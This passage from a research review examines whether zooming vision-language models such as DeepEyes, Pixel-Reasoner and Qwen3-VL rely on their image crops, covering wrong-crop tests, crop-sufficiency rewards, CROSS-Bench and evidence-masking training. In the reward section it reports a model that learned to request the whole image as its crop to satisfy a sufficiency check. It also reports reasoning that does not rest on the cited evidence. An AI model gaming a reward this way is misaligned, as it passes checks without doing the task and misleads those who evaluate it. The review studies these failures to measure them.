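All six effects of mistakes in the text were statistically significant, and none of the effects of wrong crops were. On V* Bench, wrong crops reduced the number of correct answers by a net two out of 191 for DeepEyes and three out of 183 for Pixel-Reasoner. Replacing the crop with random noise, or masking the evidence inside it, made just as little difference on that benchmark. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore the visual evidence in their reasoning. They attribute this to rewards that are given for zooming regardless of what the crop contains.

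The comparison between crops and text is uneven, though, because a crop from the wrong place usually shows something irrelevant, while the inserted mistake supports a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o was told to choose one of the question's wrong options and change every mention of the correct value to match it. A comparable visual change would show the model a black cart where the real one is green. The retained text can also protect the answer from a wrong crop, because a model that has already written "the cart is green" only needs to repeat it. The small effect of the crops is well established for these two models, but the much larger effect of the text is partly due to how the experiment was designed.

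Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *SPD-Faith Bench*. They argue that this account conflates perception with reasoning, because a model may fail to see a detail, or may see it and then write something else. Both happened in their tests, which ask for the differences between two nearly identical photographs. Sometimes the model's attention missed the changed object, and sometimes it covered the right object but the text described the wrong attribute. Swapping a crop can't distinguish between these failures.

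### What an unused crop leaves open

The original image remains available after every zoom. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a typical tool for Qwen3-VL, in which the original is image 0 and each crop takes the next number. If a model has already found the green cart in the whole image, swapping the crop doesn't change its answer, which still rests on visual evidence. The swap also wouldn't affect a model that guesses from the wording of the question, so the test by Liu and colleagues can't distinguish a harmlessly redundant crop from a language shortcut.

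DeepEyes evidently performs about as well without its crops. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, ran the same trained model with and without the tool on five benchmarks. It scored 83.3% on V* Bench both ways, and its scores on the others differed by at most 1.4 points. (Zheng and colleagues reported 90.1% on V* Bench, so the setups probably differed.) Even on the 8K images, where training with zooming had seemed to matter most, the model scored 72.6% without the tool and 72.0% with it. Training with crops may have made it better at reading whole images. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) supports this explanation, attributing most of the improvement from such training to better performance without the tool. It also finds that the training mainly makes the tool less harmful.

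A test can distinguish use of the whole image from a language shortcut only if it changes the evidence in the whole image too. Suppose a street scene contains a small green cart, and the question is "What colour is the cart?" An image editor makes a second version of the picture in which the cart is black.

| Whole image | Crop | Model that uses the crop | Model that uses the whole image | Model that uses only the question |
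|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green cart | Green cart | "Green" | "Green" | Its usual guess |
| Green cart | Another part of the street | Can't tell | "Green" | Its usual guess |
| Black cart | Green cart | "Green" | "Black" | Its usual guess |

The second row is the published test. The third row distinguishes all three models if the usual guess, found by a run with neither image nor crop, is some other colour. The tester would also have to remove the earlier reasoning, in case it already names the colour. None of this needs new technology, since Lan and colleagues used an image editor to replace objects in photographs in much the same way.

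*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 questions about small details in crowded scenes such as bookcases, maps and shop shelves. In 99% of cases, the marked target covers no more than 1% of the picture. The researchers test each model with the question alone, with the whole image but no tool, with real crops, and with black images in place of the crops. No model reached 10% from the question alone or 20% from the whole image. With real crops, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 16.3% to 56.0% and GPT-5.4 from 14.3% to 31.2%, while people reached 63.0% by majority vote. The researchers report that success depended on what the crops showed, because models did not have the same success with black images. Models rarely answered these questions correctly without crops, so when they don't use crops on V* Bench, it may be partly because its questions are too easy to need them.

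### Models that do react to wrong crops

Wang and colleagues tested four other open models by replacing every crop with one from another place while the model was still reasoning, so that it could respond to the substitution. The wrong crops considerably affected Mini-o3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, but barely affected Thyme, which zooms by writing code. The table gives accuracy on V* Bench.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Wrong crops |
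|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

Real crops added only four to seven points for the last three models, so the large drops don't measure how much evidence the crops supplied. These models could have fallen back on the whole image, but they often recognised that a crop didn't match their request and asked for another, until they ran out of attempts. This happened in 85% of Mini-o3's responses and 59% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. When the researchers forced an answer at the limit, accuracy was still well below normal, so missing answers explain only part of the drop.

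Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single crops. Before and after each one, they read off the probability of the right option minus that of the strongest wrong option. If g is this difference, the contribution of the crop's content is

VEG = g(after the real crop) − g(after a wrong crop).

The model has written the same text in both cases, so comparing them cancels out any boost that comes merely from deciding to zoom. For DeepEyes, real crops raised g by an average of 0.41 and wrong ones by 0.36, so nearly nine tenths of the increase didn't depend on what the crop showed. Zooming seems to have made the model more confident in an answer it already favoured. For Qwen3-VL-8B, real crops raised g by 0.20 and wrong ones by almost nothing, so practically all of the increase came from the crop's content. But 64% of its zooms came when g was already above 0.95 and a crop could hardly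 help. Models clearly differ in how much they depend on crops, so a result for DeepEyes shouldn't be assumed to hold for the others.

### Rewarding crops that contain the answer

Liu and colleagues propose to fix the reward by checking the crops. During training, a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the question and the crops but not the whole image. The total reward is

R = R<sub>answer</sub> + R<sub>format</sub> + α · s · m,

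where s is 1 if the second model answers correctly from the crops and 0 otherwise. The factor m favours small crops:

m = average crop size in the group / crop size in this response.

Size means the number of image tokens, the group is a set of responses to the same question, and m can't exceed 2. The researchers set α to 0.5. If the crops in a group average 400 tokens and one response uses 250, its m is 400/250 = 1.6. That response earns an extra 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 if its crops are sufficient and no extra reward if they aren't. Unlike the rewards for box overlap, this one doesn't need marked regions.

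Both factors are necessary. When trained without m, the model learned to request the entire image as its crop, usually twice per question, which satisfied the sufficiency check without the model having to find anything.

With the full reward, GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops in 75.92% of responses on V* Bench, compared with 40.98% for Pixel-Reasoner and 59.41% for DeepEyes. Human annotators ranked the models in the same order, with figures of 71.7%, 43.7% and 56.5%. Pixel-Reasoner was trained on different questions, so it is better to compare rewards on the same fine-tuned model. The new reward clearly improved the crops by this comparison, since rewarding only answers and format led to crops sufficient to answer the question in 28.8% of responses, and adding Pixel-Reasoner's bonus lowered this to 7.9%. *CodeV* (2025) found that accurate models often crop regions without the evidence,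 and it similarly scores each tool output by whether it is useful for the question.

It is much less clear that the answers came to depend on these crops. The reward depends on whether another model could answer from them, and the model in training still sees the whole image. Wrong crops now reduce accuracy on V* Bench by 3.66 points, which is statistically significant but amounts to seven questions. On HR-Bench they reduce it by 0.63 points at 4K and 1.66 at 8K, and neither overall effect is significant. Replacing the crop with noise or masking the evidence also has no significant effect on V* Bench.

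The effect of mistakes in the text grew along with the crop effect, from 8.20 points for Pixel-Reasoner to 17.80 for the new model. In both models, the text effect on V* Bench was about five times the crop effect, so there is no sign that crops became more important relative to text.

Better crops didn't reliably bring better answers. The new model scored 91.1% on V* Bench, five points above Pixel-Reasoner. On the 4K images it scored 72.5%, below DeepEyes at 76.3%, even though it had sufficient crops more often (51.4% against 44.1%). Across models and types of question, Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between accuracy and either of their measures of crop quality. This is what one would expect if the models often answer from the whole image. A sufficient crop is still useful for checking an answer, as long as the reader doesn't assume the model based its answer on that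 crop.

### Whether evidence supports the right answer

A model can also use a crop and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) introduces CROSS-Bench to test for this. In its main example, a boy in orange holds a blue umbrella and a woman in black holds a red one. If the question is about the boy's umbrella, a view of it should make "blue" more likely, but a view of the woman's umbrella should not make "red" more likely, even if the model reads the colour correctly. That view should support "red" only if the question is about the woman's umbrella.

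The benchmark has 28,000 questions with two to five possible answers, and 960 of the test questions come with altered evidence. For 707 of these, the question and evidence can change together so that another answer becomes correct. The main score, transfer, compares the benefit to the new answer with the original benefit:

transfer = average of min(1, rise of the new answer / rise of the original answer).

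Each rise is measured from the model's probability for that answer without added evidence, and a fall counts as zero. The average includes only questions where the original evidence raised the probability of its answer by more than one percentage point. Suppose the model starts at 0.40 for "blue" and 0.30 for "red". The view of the boy's umbrella raises "blue" to 0.70, a rise of 0.30. After the change to the woman's umbrella, "red" is at 0.48, a rise of 0.18, so transfer is 0.18 / 0.30, or 0.6. A second score, leakage, measures how much of the old answer's rise remains after the change. If "blue" is still at 0.43, leakage is 0.03 / 0.30, or 0.1.

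The paper also presents a method, RIVET, which adds components to a multimodal model without retraining it. These components identify which facts the question needs, find the relevant objects, read their properties and record which object belongs to whom, such as whose umbrella is whose. RIVET then evaluates how the evidence bears on each possible answer separately. The last step multiplies the whole evidence-based adjustment by a single number between 0 and 1, so it can weaken the evidence's effect but can't redirect it to a different answer.

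| System | Accuracy | Transfer | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 71.0% | 0.427 | 0.253 |
| DeepEyes | 75.1% | 0.462 | 0.283 |
| TreeVGR | 74.0% | 0.497 | 0.308 |
| Unconstrained combination of evidence | 84.6% | 0.072 | 0.657 |
| Comparison system of equal capacity | 84.3% | 0.512 | 0.286 |
| RIVET | 83.3% | 0.651 | 0.205 |

The last three systems received the same evidence. The unconstrained one had the highest accuracy but almost no transfer, and when the question changed, most of its benefit still went to the old answer.

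The improvement from 0.512 to 0.651 is measured against a system with the same training that pools the evidence regardless of which answer it supports. The improvement held on the questions that both systems could be scored on, and in three repeated training runs. On 320 independently written questions, the two systems scored 0.447 and 0.563, but that difference was inconclusive.

The transfer score has a weakness for complete models such as DeepEyes. It compares the new answer with the estimate for the *original* question, so "red" could become more likely just because the question now asks about the woman, whose umbrella is visible in the whole image. A companion test avoids this by keeping the question fixed and changing only the evidence. On 638 questions, relevant evidence raised the log-probability of the answer it supported by 0.229 with RIVET and 0.225 with the comparison system.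 Evidence about the wrong object or role raised it by 0.022 with RIVET and 0.063 with the comparison system. RIVET was better at ignoring irrelevant evidence on this measure, but the same comparison using probabilities instead of log-probabilities was inconclusive.

In a variation on the wrong-evidence control, the researchers shuffled the records of which evidence belongs to which object. RIVET's accuracy on the full test set fell only from 71.3% to 71.0%, but transfer on the altered questions, a more specific measure, fell from 0.651 to 0.296. Shrestha and colleagues had likewise found in 2020 that accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the evidence was correct.

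### Training with the evidence removed

*DeFacto* (2025) trains a model to answer from the right region and to abstain when the image has been altered to remove the critical evidence. This targets shortcuts more directly than rewarding good crops, because a guess from the question's wording is wrong whenever the evidence is absent. The paper reports improvements in accuracy and grounding, and its ablations support the use of the altered images. Automatic detectors choose the regions, so some regions are wrong. This training also needs examples with an irrelevant region hidden. Otherwise, a model could learn to abstain whenever it sees a patch, just as some models took a glove-shaped patch as a sign of a glove.

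The method in *Faithful-MR1* also masks the evidence during training. It does this to find the words at which to reward the model for attending to the image. An earlier training stage teaches the model to attend to the marked regions before it starts reasoning. The method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 45.5% to 51.3%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data reached 47.9%.

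The result on DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, is the most relevant to shortcuts. A problem counts as solved only if the model answers ten visual variants of it correctly, so a fixed guess rarely helps. The starting model solved 20.4%, ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 22.2%, and Faithful-MR1 reached 26.8%. Better mathematical reasoning would also raise this score, and the figures combine the effects of both training stages, so they don't isolate the benefit of masking the evidence.
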